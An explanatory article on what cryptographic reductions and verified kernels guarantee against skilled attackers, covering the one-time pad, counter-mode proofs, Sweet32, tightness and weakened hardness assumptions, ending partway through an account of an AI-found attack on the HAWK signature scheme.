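# Security proofs and attacker skill: what cryptographic reductions and verified kernels guarantee

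## What a security proof claims about attackers

A security proof is a mathematical argument that no attacker of a stated kind can break a system in a stated way. Cryptographers write such proofs for encryption and signature schemes. Engineers write them for programs, mostly small and critical ones such as compilers and operating system kernels, and have a computer check every step. In both fields the theorem covers every attacker of the stated kind, including unknown attackers and those using methods nobody has thought of yet.

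A test only shows that particular attempts failed. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service uses to decode video, is among the most heavily tested programs. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

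Running the line was not enough, for a reason that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain. A video frame consists of slices. For each block of the picture FFmpeg records the number of the slice that owns it, in a table with 16-bit entries, and it fills the unused entries with 65,535. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so the numbers never get that high. An attacker who builds a frame out of 65,536 slices produces one slice numbered 65,535. The decoder finds a match between that slice and an unused entry, treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as real, and writes outside its memory. (Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.)

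A proof that the decoder never writes outside its memory would have to hold for every file, including the one with 65,536 slices. Any attempt at that proof would have failed, because that file made the decoder write outside its memory.

Böhme (2024) argues in *Guarantees in Software Security* that a tool's failure to detect a flaw tells us nothing about whether an exploitable one exists. This slightly overstates the case, because a maintainer can use a clean testing record to estimate how often ordinary files will crash the program. But that estimate doesn't apply to attackers, who don't send ordinary files. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Testing is especially unsuited to encryption, since a ciphertext looks equally garbled whether or not somebody can read it.

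### The form of the claim

A scheme is secure, in the wording of Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". With the conditions written out, a typical theorem has this form:

*For every adversary in the class, in this model, if these premises hold, the adversary's advantage is at most ε.*

The adversary class is the set of attackers that the proof covers. Whoever writes the proof defines this class by what the attackers can observe, what they can send and how much they can compute. Advantage is how much better an attacker does than guessing, and the proof's author must also supply the number ε.

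Cryptographers usually measure an attacker's advantage with a game. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a UNCG course handout, describes the game for encryption. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. A referee flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Someone who always answers "the first" wins half the time, so the handout defines advantage as the distance between the win rate and one half. Doubling that distance gives a scale from 0, for guessing, to 1, for an attacker who wins every time.

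A proof usually can't show that ε is exactly zero, because an attacker can always pick a key at random, test it against a few sample encryptions, and flip a coin if it doesn't fit. Against a cipher with 128-bit keys, this gives an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. That is too small to matter in practice, but ε must be at least that large for the theorem to hold.

The "specified break" is harder to define than it seems. Katz and Lindell report that when they ask students to define secure encryption, the first answer is often that no adversary can find the key. A scheme that ignores its key and outputs the message unchanged meets that definition. Requiring that no attacker can find the whole message is also too weak, since a scheme could then reveal nine tenths of an employment contract, including the salary. They therefore require that the attacker cannot compute any function of the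 message from the ciphertext. The guessing game tests this requirement, because an attacker who could learn any property of a message could win by choosing one message with the property and one without.

### Power, access and skill

An attacker can be stronger by having more computers, by being able to see or send more, or by being better at finding methods of attack. A security theorem treats the last quite differently from the other two.

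A security theorem specifies how much computation an attacker may use. It may allow 2⁸⁰ steps, any number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the key length, or unlimited steps. The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who exceeds the limit.

A security definition also specifies what the attacker can access, and a small change in that access can matter more than any amount of computing power. Suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, and a sender will transmit either "Yes" or "No". An eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext may have no way to tell which it is. But if the attacker also has a device that encrypts whatever she types without revealing the key, she can encrypt "Yes" and compare the result with the ciphertext she intercepted. This takes one query, however long the key is, and a proof of security against eavesdroppers doesn't rule it out. Cryptographers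 call such a device an oracle, and an attack in which the attacker may use it a chosen-plaintext attack.

Security proofs set no corresponding limit on skill. Under what Katz and Lindell call the "arbitrary adversary principle", the designer may make assumptions about the attacker's capabilities but not about her strategy. Goldreich (2019) explains in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that this is because the attacker acts after the design is finished and will try what the designer did not envision. The theorem therefore covers every algorithm within the limits, known or unknown, including both the crudest search through all keys and the best method a mathematician will come up with in 2060.

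The limits on computing don't limit the attacker's skill either, because they apply to running the attack and exclude the work of discovering it. A fast program that took ten years to devise still counts as a fast program. The theorem in effect bounds how well the attacker can do with the best method in the class, however hard that method is to find.

A security proof can apply even to a gifted codebreaker who works by intuition rather than by an algorithm, because her attack reaches the system only as a series of queries and a guess. If the proof allows unlimited computation, it doesn't matter how she arrived at them. If the proof limits computation, it must assume that a computer within the limit could imitate anything a brain can do, an assumption few cryptographers worry about. The UNCG handout treats whether intuition is an algorithm as a philosophical question, and observes that attacks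 on modern ciphers need automation anyway.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, a cipher simple enough to work by hand, is the clearest example of a cipher with a security proof that doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. Frank Miller invented it in 1882, and Vernam and Mauborgne invented it again in 1917, according to Young, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. To encrypt a message, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds a random key letter to each letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any sum above 25.

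Suppose the message is STAY and the sender has drawn the key QJXD. S is 18 and Q is 16, which makes 34, or 8 after subtracting 26, and 8 is I. The other letters work the same way, and the ciphertext is ICXB. An attacker with unlimited computers can try all 26⁴ = 456,976 keys. Among the results are these:

| Key tried | Message it gives for ICXB |
|---|---|
| QJXD | STAY |
| WOCX | MOVE |
| DRTX | FLEE |

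The full list contains every four-letter string exactly once. After doing all the work she can, the attacker has a list of all possible messages, which she could have written down before intercepting anything.

In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, made this exact. He asked how safe a cipher is when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower", and he let the enemy know everything about the system except the key. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext never changes the probabilities that the enemy assigns to the possible messages. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of message M after seeing ciphertext E is

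P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E).

P(M | E) equals P(M), whatever the attacker believed beforehand, exactly when P(E | M) = P(E) for every message and every ciphertext. This means every message must be equally likely to produce a given ciphertext. The one-time pad meets this condition. An attacker who thought STAY had a probability of 70% and MOVE 30% has no reason to change those probabilities after intercepting ICXB, because each message had one chance in 456,976 of becoming ICXB, so her advantage in the guessing game is exactly zero.

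Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages, so for arbitrary text the key must be as long as the text. Any given message must be able to turn into any of the ciphertexts, and each of these needs a different key. There are at least as many ciphertexts as messages, since otherwise the recipient couldn't decrypt. Shannon saw a use for such systems between the highest levels of command, or where only a "yes" or "no" will ever be sent.

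The other conditions on the key are just as strict. It has to be random. None of the keys in the table is a word, and if the sender had picked her keys from a dictionary, an attacker could rule out most of the candidate messages. The key also has to stay secret, and the sender may use it only once. If she uses QJXD again to send MOVE, the ciphertext is CXSH. An attacker can then subtract one ciphertext from the other, letter by letter, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. Of roughly 209 billion pairs of four-letter strings, only 456,976 fit that difference, and few of those are pairs of English words. Vernam's original machine repeated its key, and Cryptosmith's *One-Time Pads* (2007) describes the result as easy to break even when the key was very long.

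Even when used correctly, a one-time pad guarantees only secrecy. An attacker who guesses that the message is STAY can add the difference between MOVE and STAY to the ciphertext in transit. The recipient gets CXSH, subtracts the key and reads MOVE. The attacker has learned nothing about the message, but the recipient may move an army because of the change. This is consistent with Shannon's theorem, which does not rule out changes to a message.

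Proofs of this sort, which hold against unlimited computation, give information-theoretic security. Most cryptography in use offers only computational security, which *Formalization of security* (2026) traces to Goldwasser and Micali. A short key can then protect a great deal of traffic, but only against attackers whose computations are feasible. Theorists commonly take "feasible" to mean polynomial in the key length, and require the attacker's advantage to be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below one over any polynomial. Choosing an actual key length requires a concrete bound on the advantage an attacker can gain with a given number of steps and queries. Both approaches assume that the required hard problems exist, which Shannon did not need to assume. Nobody has proved that they do, and Goldreich writes that cryptographers have no choice but to assume it.

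### Two kinds of proof

Most proofs in modern cryptography are reductions, which are procedures that turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to another problem, such as factoring a large number. If no feasible computation solves that problem, no feasible attack on the scheme exists. The claim that the problem is hard is called the hardness assumption, and it has not been proved.

In a proof about software, an engineer writes a formal description of what the program must do and proves that the program behaves only in ways the description allows. This property is called functional correctness. A program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, checks each step. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. The theorem treats an attack as input to the kernel, and it covers whatever a hostile program sends, however its author came up with it.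 There is usually no limit on the attacker's computation and no ε, so in this respect a verified kernel is more like the one-time pad than like public-key encryption.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares cryptographers, who rely on the hardness of a mathematical problem, with systems engineers, who rely on a trusted base that the attacker cannot tamper with. Everything in that base has to work. Describing what either kind of proof relies on requires four terms.

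The **model** is the mathematical description of the system, machine and attacker that the theorem is about. Katz and Lindell describe smart cards that used encryption schemes with correct security proofs. Attackers still worked out the key by measuring the card's power consumption, which the model did not include.

A **premise** is anything the proof takes as given. Hardness assumptions are premises, and so is the statement that the processor works as its manual describes. Some premises are easy to overlook. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the proof of CompCert, a C compiler, shows that the compiled code behaves like the source code, provided that the source program does nothing the C standard leaves undefined. In *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers of the seL4 kernel call the premises the place "where fault can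 still occur". They also defend having premises, because a complete list leaves a few small and specific items to worry about instead of many thousands of lines of code.

The **specification** is the formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. *The Proof*, an account by Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified seL4, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for zero-knowledge proofs, points out that a proof of a misstated or empty theorem passes the checker while establishing nothing. A cryptographer makes the same mistake by requiring only that a cipher hide its key, because a cipher that prints the message can meet that requirement.

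The **trusted base** is everything that must be right for the proof's conclusion to hold in the real system: code, hardware, tools and definitions. According to the notes for CS 161, a computer security course, anything outside the trusted base can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating the system's security goals. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof's trusted base includes a formal description of the RISC-V processor, the Rocq proof checker, three axioms, hand-written models of the disk and other devices, the compiler and linker, and the initial contents of the disk. These items can be wrong, and the team found and fixed a bug in the processor description during the work.

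Engineers can shrink a trusted base, but no one can leave all the checking to a machine. In *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a large computer search settles a question about sorting circuits. The search program outputs a certificate, which a much simpler program with its own machine-checked proof verifies, so nobody has to trust the search program. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, separates whether a proof follows the rules of its formal system from whether the theorem means what people take it to mean. A short, readable checker can answer the first question, but people have to judge the second.

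If a security theorem is correct, then, extra skill doesn't help an attacker within the class it covers. Böhme quotes the security researcher Dorothy Denning, who recalls seeing "system after system defeated by people who thought of something new". Both can be true because attackers can use their skill to refute a hardness assumption or find an effect that the model leaves out. This leaves open how far a proof makes a real system's security independent of the attacker's skill.

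## How a reduction turns an attack into the solution of a hard problem

A cryptographic reduction is a proof by contradiction. The cryptographer assumes that somebody can break the scheme, then writes a program that uses the attack to solve the problem believed to be hard.

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) credits Goldwasser and Micali with the first formal definitions of secure encryption. In 1984 the two also gave an encryption scheme with a reduction. The receiver publishes a large number N, the product of two primes that she keeps secret. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number, divides by N and transmits the remainder. To send a 1, he transmits a number that passes the same quick tests but isn't the remainder of any square. An eavesdropper who can read the bits can therefore tell remainders of squares from the other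 numbers. Nobody has published a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer without the two primes.

Theorems in this tradition show that the attacker's advantage is negligible as keys grow, which establishes very little about a key of any particular length. Suppose a proof limits the advantage to k²⁰/2ᵏ for a key of k bits. This bound is negligible because 2ᵏ eventually outgrows every polynomial. But at k = 128 it equals 2¹⁴⁰/2¹²⁸, or 4,096, which gives no information because an advantage can't exceed 1.

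In the 1990s Bellare, Rogaway and others began to put explicit numbers into their theorems, an approach they call concrete security. Bellare and colleagues compare the older practice to asking only whether a computer can solve a problem in polynomial time, and not how long it takes. They also count the attacker's running time separately from the amount of ciphertext she sees, because she can compute on her own machine for as long as she likes but has to get ciphertexts from the victim.

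### Counter mode

Counter mode is a good scheme for following a whole proof because the proof is short and the scheme is widely used. In *Evaluation of Some Blockcipher Modes of Operation*, Rogaway (2011) considers it the best of the standard methods for keeping messages secret.

A block cipher, such as AES, takes a key and a block of n bits and returns another block of n bits (n is 128 for AES). Anyone with the key can reverse this, so two different blocks encrypted under the same key never give the same result. Most messages are longer than one block, and a mode of operation is a method for encrypting them with the cipher.

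Encryption can be insecure even with a good cipher if the mode of operation is bad. The most obvious mode, electronic codebook (ECB), encrypts each block of the message separately. In their lecture notes *Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway break it with a single query. The attacker submits two messages, one with a block of zeros followed by a block of ones and the other with two blocks of zeros, and the referee encrypts one of them. If the two ciphertext blocks are the same, the attacker knows that the referee encrypted the message that was all zeros. She is right every time, so her advantage is 1, even if AES is flawless and she knows nothing about the key.

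In counter mode, the sender applies the cipher to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, rather than to the message, and uses the results as a pad. The sender then combines the pad with the message by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. With toy blocks of four bits, suppose the cipher turns 1 into 1011 and 2 into 0010. The message 0110 1100 then becomes 1101 1110, and applying the same pad again recovers the message. The next message starts from 3, because reusing a counter value would reuse part of the pad.

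Bellare and Rogaway call the result a "pseudo one-time pad". Its key is only 128 bits long, and Shannon proved that a short key can't give perfect secrecy for long messages, so an attacker with unlimited computing power must be able to learn something. The proof has to show how little an attacker can learn with limited computing power.

### The proof, step by step

The game is the earlier guessing game with many pairs of messages instead of one. If the referee's coin comes up heads, he encrypts the left-hand message of every pair; otherwise he encrypts the right-hand one. The attacker sees each ciphertext before choosing her next pair. If she guesses the coin correctly with probability w, her advantage is 2w − 1. She can learn the encryption of a message by putting it on both sides of a pair, so this game includes the chosen-plaintext attack on "Yes" and "No". Let σ be the total number of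 blocks that the referee encrypts for her.

Now suppose the referee replaces the cipher with coin flips. For each counter value, he flips n coins and uses the outcome as the next block of the pad. Cryptographers call such a table of coin flips a random function. The counter never repeats, so every block of the pad is fresh and random, and the scheme is a real one-time pad. The ciphertexts reveal nothing about the coin that chose left or right, so the attacker wins with probability exactly 1/2, whatever she does and however long she computes.

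Her entire advantage against real counter mode must therefore come from a difference between the cipher and the coin flips, and the reduction uses that difference.

**Building the distinguisher.** Suppose a cryptanalyst has a sealed box. He can put in a block and get a block back. The box contains either the cipher with a secret random key or a random function, and he wants to know which. He has no idea how to attack the cipher, but he does have a copy of the attacker's program, so he writes a short program around it:

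1. Flip a coin to choose left or right.
2. Run the attacker's program. Whenever it submits a pair of messages, encrypt the chosen one in counter mode, using the box in place of the cipher, and return the ciphertext.
3. When the attacker's program outputs its guess, answer "cipher" if the guess is right and "random function" if it is wrong.

If the box contains the cipher, the attacker's program is in the real game, and the cryptanalyst's program answers "cipher" with probability w. If the box contains a random function, the cryptanalyst's program answers "cipher" with probability 1/2. The cryptanalyst's advantage is the difference, w − 1/2, which measures how well he can tell the two apart. This is half the attacker's advantage of 2w − 1. For example, an attacker who wins 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02 and gives the cryptanalyst an advantage of 0.01 against the cipher.

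The reduction sends σ blocks to the box and takes as long as the attacker's program, plus a little time for counting and XOR. Bellare and Rogaway include the length of a program in its running time, so the size of an enormous precomputed table adds to the attacker's running time.

**Correcting for collisions.** A block cipher differs from a random function in one obvious way. A random function can give the same output for two inputs, and a block cipher can't, because then nobody could run it backwards. The fair comparison for a cipher is a random permutation, meaning a random shuffle of all 2ⁿ blocks. With σ inputs there are σ(σ − 1)/2 pairs, and a random function gives both members of a pair the same output with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance of any repeat is therefore at most σ²/2ⁿ⁺¹. If there is no repeat, a random function looks exactly like a random permutation, so switching from one to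 the other changes the cryptanalyst's advantage by at most that amount. Doubling everything gives the theorem:

Adv(attacker) ≤ 2 · Adv(cipher) + σ²/2ⁿ

Here Adv(cipher) is the largest advantage that any program with the cryptanalyst's resources can reach in telling the cipher from a random permutation. Rogaway states the bound with both terms halved, as Adv(cipher) + σ²/2ⁿ⁺¹, because his game measures how well an attacker can tell ciphertexts from random bits. An attacker who can tell left ciphertexts from right ones with advantage ε can tell at least one of the two kinds from random bits with advantage ε/2.

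### Putting in numbers

Nobody can calculate Adv(cipher) for AES, so the user of the theorem has to assume a value. If no method beats trying keys, a program that tries 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ keys has an advantage of about 2⁻⁴⁸.

The collision term σ²/2ⁿ needs no assumption. After 2³² blocks it equals 2⁶⁴/2ⁿ. For a cipher with 128-bit blocks this is 2⁻⁶⁴, which nobody needs to worry about. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks it is 1, and the theorem no longer limits the attacker in any way. In terms of the amount of data that a user encrypts under one key, the term grows as follows:

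| Data under one key | Collision term, 64-bit blocks | Collision term, 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁶ |
| 1 gigabyte | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁶ |
| 32 gigabytes | 1 | 2⁻⁶⁶ |
| 1 terabyte | above 1 | 2⁻⁵⁶ |
| 256 exabytes | above 1 | 1 |

A bound of 1 doesn't show that an attack exists, since the proof may overestimate the attacker's chances. In this case, though, an attack does exist. The attacker gives the referee two long messages, one of identical blocks and one of random blocks. The pad never repeats a block, so the ciphertext of the identical blocks has no repeats, but the ciphertext of the random blocks probably has one once it is about 2ⁿᐟ² blocks long. If she sees a repeat, she knows the referee encrypted the random blocks. The attack works equally well against every block cipher, however strong.

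### Sweet32

In 2016 users were still sending a good deal of traffic through ciphers with 64-bit blocks, such as 3DES and Blowfish, mostly in cipher block chaining (CBC). In this older mode, the sender XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block and then encrypts the result. Bellare and colleagues had proved a bound for CBC in 1997, with a collision term about the same size as counter mode's, and had published a matching attack.

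Collisions do more damage in CBC. If two ciphertext blocks are equal, the cipher's inputs were equal too. An attacker can then XOR the ciphertext blocks preceding each of them to get the XOR of the two corresponding message blocks. If she knows one message block, she can recover the other.

*On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) reports that practitioners knew about collision attacks but dismissed them, because the attacker needs to know part of the traffic and gets only a few secret bits per gigabyte. An international (ISO) standard advised that a cipher with n-bit blocks would be safe for up to 2ⁿᐟ² blocks under one key, although the chance of a collision is about 39% by then. Rogaway had warned in 2011 that these attacks could be a serious concern for 64-bit blocks, and had advised users to change keys often.

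Bhargavan and Leurent then carried out the attack, now known as Sweet32, on ordinary web traffic. The victim opens a page containing the attacker's script, which makes the browser continuously send requests to a website where the victim has logged in. The browser attaches the same secret cookie to every request. The attacker records the encrypted traffic and waits for a collision between a block of the cookie and a block whose contents she knows. She needed about 785 gigabytes. Against 3DES, the attack took 38 hours and recovered the 16-byte cookie. Against Blowfish, in OpenVPN's default configuration, it took 19 hours and recovered a password token of the same length.

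785 gigabytes is roughly 2³⁶·⁵ blocks, enough for a few hundred collisions. Most are useless because they pair two blocks of the request that the attacker could already predict.

Sweet32 didn't affect most of the web. Bhargavan and Leurent found that 1–2% of encrypted web connections used 3DES, and they estimated that at least 0.6% were vulnerable, since many servers close a connection long before it has carried enough data for the attack. But the attacker needed no new insight into 3DES or Blowfish, just a fast connection and enough time, and never learned a key. Anyone could have calculated how much data it would take for the guarantee to run out by putting n = 64 into the 1997 bound.

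By the same arithmetic, anyone who can't give up 64-bit blocks can reduce the risk by changing keys often. Bhargavan and Leurent estimate that if both sides change keys after every megabyte, they can exchange about a petabyte before collisions become a significant danger.

### Tightness, and what happens with many users

The factor of 2 in the counter-mode theorem lowers the proven security by one bit. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses only about this much when it converts an attack into a solution. A loose reduction may lose a factor of a million or far more, so it matters a great deal what the proof still guarantees for the keys people use.

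In *Another Look at Tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011) studied message authentication codes (MACs) in a setting with many users. Counter mode, like the one-time pad, doesn't detect changes made to a message in transit, so senders usually use a MAC to compute a short tag from the message and a secret key, and attach it to the message. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the message if the tags don't match. A MAC is deterministic if the same key and message always give the same tag.

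Suppose a MAC is secure for one user, and N users each pick their own key. An attacker succeeds if she forges a tag for any of them. The natural reduction turns her program into an attack on one particular user. A cryptanalyst puts that user at a random position among the N, invents keys for the other N − 1, and runs the program on all of them. Nothing in the program's input reveals which user is the target, so its forgery is for that user only one time in N. If the program succeeds with probability ε, the cryptanalyst therefore succeeds with probability ε/N.

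For deterministic MACs, a better proof can't avoid this loss, because an attacker can gain that much. Suppose 2²⁰ users, about a million, have 80-bit keys. The attacker collects each user's tag on the same message, perhaps a standard greeting, and stores the tags in a table. Then she tries keys one after another, computing the greeting's tag under each and looking it up in the table. Each trial tests a key against all the users at once, so she can expect to find some user's key after about 2⁸⁰/2²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ trials. A thousand machines that each try a billion keys per second would need about two weeks, compared with some 38,000 years to find the key of one chosen user.

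With 2ᵏ keys in use, finding any one of them is about 2ᵏ times easier than finding a particular one. The attack also works on counter mode if all users start their counters at 1 and begin their messages with the same known block. The attacker can't choose her victim, so the attack is much more useful to a thief who will take any account than to a spy who wants one ambassador's mail. Longer keys solve the problem and add little overhead. With 128-bit keys and four billion users, finding one key still takes about 2⁹⁶ trials.

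Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that such a MAC gives users less security than it should if its designer chose the key length without allowing for the loss. They found similar shortfalls in other published protocols and question whether loose proofs have much practical value. Menezes has continued this criticism with his colleague Koblitz as part of a wider critique of security proofs. In his 2012 talk *Another Look at Provable Security*, Menezes argued that it is often hard to tell what a proof means in practice if it is loose or considers only a single user.

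For many loose reductions, nobody knows whether an attack could exploit the loss. Suppose a reduction loses a factor of 2⁶⁰ and rests on a problem that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2⁶⁸ steps. The thousand machines would get through 2⁶⁸ steps in nine years, and an organisation with more machines would do it sooner. The scheme may well be as strong as the underlying problem, but the proof doesn't establish this. A loose reduction therefore leaves the designer worse off "in either assurance or running time", as Bellare and colleagues put it. She can choose a harder problem, with longer keys and slower encryption, until the guarantee reaches 2¹²⁸ steps again, or she can trust that nobody will find an attack that takes between 2⁶⁸ and 2¹²⁸ steps.

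Loose proofs still rule out structural flaws such as the one in ECB. The attack on ECB takes one query and almost no computing. If a scheme with the 2⁶⁰ loss had a similar flaw, the reduction would turn the attack into a program that tells the cipher from a random permutation with advantage 2⁻⁶⁰ in very little time. Trying a million keys in the same time gives an advantage of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁸, so such a program would be a major result about AES. A loose proof is therefore good evidence that the scheme uses its cipher sensibly, which is a large part of what a designer wants to know.

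The reply works only for attacks that need little computation. An ingenious attack that takes 2⁹⁰ steps instead of the expected 2¹²⁸ would contradict a tight proof but not the loose one. A looser proof therefore leaves more room for an attacker's skill.

### One problem left to attack

In the counter-mode proof, the cryptanalyst uses the attacker's program only by giving it ciphertexts and reading its guess. His construction would work just as well if nobody understood the program or if it relied on mathematics that doesn't exist yet. Bellare and Rogaway consider this the great strength of the method, because nobody has to know how an attack works to be sure that it will fail. That certainty holds as long as the cipher is good, the user stays well below the collision limit and the proof contains no mistake.

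Before the proof, anyone assessing counter mode had to consider the cipher, the counter, the way the pad is combined with the message, and any interaction among these. After it, the only open question within the model is whether anyone can tell AES from a random permutation. The security of many other schemes depends on the same question, so cryptanalysts know where to focus, and they have been working on AES for more than 25 years. However talented an attacker is, any attack she finds on counter mode that doesn't rely on collisions also gives her a way to distinguish AES from a random permutation, with half the advantage and nearly the same resources. Nobody has proved that no such attack exists, and cryptographers have been wrong about other problems they believed were hard.

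## When a hardness assumption weakens or fails

Nobody has proved that AES is hard to tell from a random permutation or that large numbers are hard to factor. Either proof would settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Finding an encryption key belongs to NP, because anyone who has a few messages and their ciphertexts can quickly check whether a candidate key fits. If P equals NP, a computer can also find the key quickly. (The one-time pad is an exception because every key fits.) A proof that some cipher with short keys resists every polynomial-time attack would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which has been an open problem since 1971.

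Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that any particular cipher is secure. It would mean that no fast program solves every instance of the hardest problems in NP. A fast program might still solve nearly all instances, and an attacker who wants a user's key needs to solve only one random instance.

In 1978, Merkle and Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the subset-sum problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The problem is among the hardest in NP, but some lists are easy. In 2, 3, 7, 14, each number exceeds the sum of those before it, so anyone can find the numbers that make 16 by taking the largest that fits (14), then the next (2). The recipient needs an easy list to decrypt, so Merkle and Hellman started with one and disguised it by multiplication. By 1982, Shamir had found a fast way to undo the disguise. His attack relies on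 the special structure of the scheme's lists, so it does not make subset sum easier in general.

Cryptographers need problems whose instances a program can generate together with their solutions, and those instances must be hard on average. They choose these problems largely by how well the problems have withstood attack. A public attack broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate, in an hour on a laptop, while public attacks on AES-128 have reduced its security only from 128 bits to about 126.

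### Attacks that exist but that nobody knows

Some hardness assumptions are false if taken literally. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Signature schemes usually sign the fingerprint, so they are secure only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, because there are 2²⁵⁷ messages of 257 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ fingerprints. There is therefore a very short program that contains two colliding messages and prints them in a few microseconds, so the assumption that no feasible program finds a collision is false for SHA-256 and every other fixed hash function.

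Rogaway took up this problem in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006). Theorists had avoided it by assuming that users pick a hash function at random from a family too large for a short program to contain a collision for every member, but users of SHA-256 all use the same fixed function. Rogaway instead made the reduction itself the theorem, giving an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision for the particular hash function in use. Anyone who has an attack can therefore produce a collision, so users are safe as long as nobody knows one.

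A hash function's security can depend on nobody knowing how to find two files with the same hash, and that can change. In February 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI released two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. A program that prints those two files was always mathematically possible, but nobody was able to write it until the files were found.

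Ciphers have the same problem. The cryptanalyst described earlier has a sealed box that contains either AES with a random key or a random permutation. He could use a program that encrypts a block of zeros and answers "AES" if the first bit of the result is 1. With a random permutation, that bit is 1 exactly half the time. With AES it depends on the key, and over all 2¹²⁸ keys the numbers of ones and zeros are almost certainly unequal. If the bits behave like coin flips, the number of ones typically differs from half by about 2⁶³, so either this program or the one that gives the opposite answer has an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁵. Testing a single key takes about the same effort and gives an advantage of about 2⁻¹²⁸. One of the two programs therefore has about 2⁶³ times the advantage of key search, but nobody knows which one, and the obvious way to find out is to go through all 2¹²⁸ keys.

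Bernstein and Lange examined attacks of this kind in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013). On P-256, a common elliptic curve, finding a secret key normally takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. They described an attack that uses a precomputed table to find the key in only about 2⁸⁵ steps, but computing the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰. The usual definitions count the length of such a table as part of the attacker's resources, but not the work of computing it. Bernstein and Lange concluded that these attacks pose no danger to users and that the definitions describe real attackers badly.

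An attacker's skill matters to a reduction because the theorem covers every program, but the assumption people actually rely on covers only programs that somebody can find. A better mathematician, or one with better tools, can find more of them. In 2026, AI systems that were very good at finding such programs attacked several assumptions.

### HAWK

NIST, the US standards agency, runs public competitions for cryptography that would resist attacks by a large quantum computer. Such a computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most of the internet, by running an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, was one of nine schemes to reach the third round in May 2026, and the only one that used lattices.

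A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding and subtracting whole multiples of basis vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate all points in the plane with whole-number coordinates, and so do (5, 3) and (3, 2). HAWK's private key is a basis like the second one, and the public key reveals only the lengths of its vectors and the angles between them. In the example, these are given by the squared lengths 34 and 13 and the inner product 21. Anyone can find a matching basis for numbers this small by trial and error, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, uses 1,024 dimensions.

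*HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) specifies a signature scheme whose security rests on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can solve smLIP, the problem of recovering a matching basis from the public key. The second is that nobody can solve omSVP, in which the attacker sees many short lattice vectors and has to produce one more. A reduction turns any program that forges signatures into one that solves omSVP.

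The second assumption had already failed once. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that turns one short vector into another, which let anyone win the omSVP game. The designers changed the rules to exclude this trick, and the reduction still worked with about the same loss. Bos and colleagues also concede that, at HAWK's key sizes, the reduction relies on a version of omSVP that is easy to solve. They could have avoided this with larger keys, but instead they treated the theorem as evidence that the design was sound and set the key sizes by experimenting with the best attacks they knew. The theorem therefore put no useful limit on an attacker at those sizes, even before anyone had a better attack.

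In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a further symmetry of the lattice could halve the problem's dimension, which would halve the number of security bits. They knew of no way to obtain such a symmetry and judged HAWK unaffected. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers.

Claude Mythos Preview found a way to obtain what van Gent and Pulles required. HAWK stores its vectors as polynomials, and the attack starts by replacing X with −X, which flips the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), all earlier attacks on this problem used a different symmetry, complex conjugation. With the new symmetry, an attacker can compute a smaller lattice from the public key, and a shortest vector in that lattice meets van Gent and Pulles's requirement. For HAWK-512, the attacker then only has to search for shortest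 vectors in 257 dimensions.

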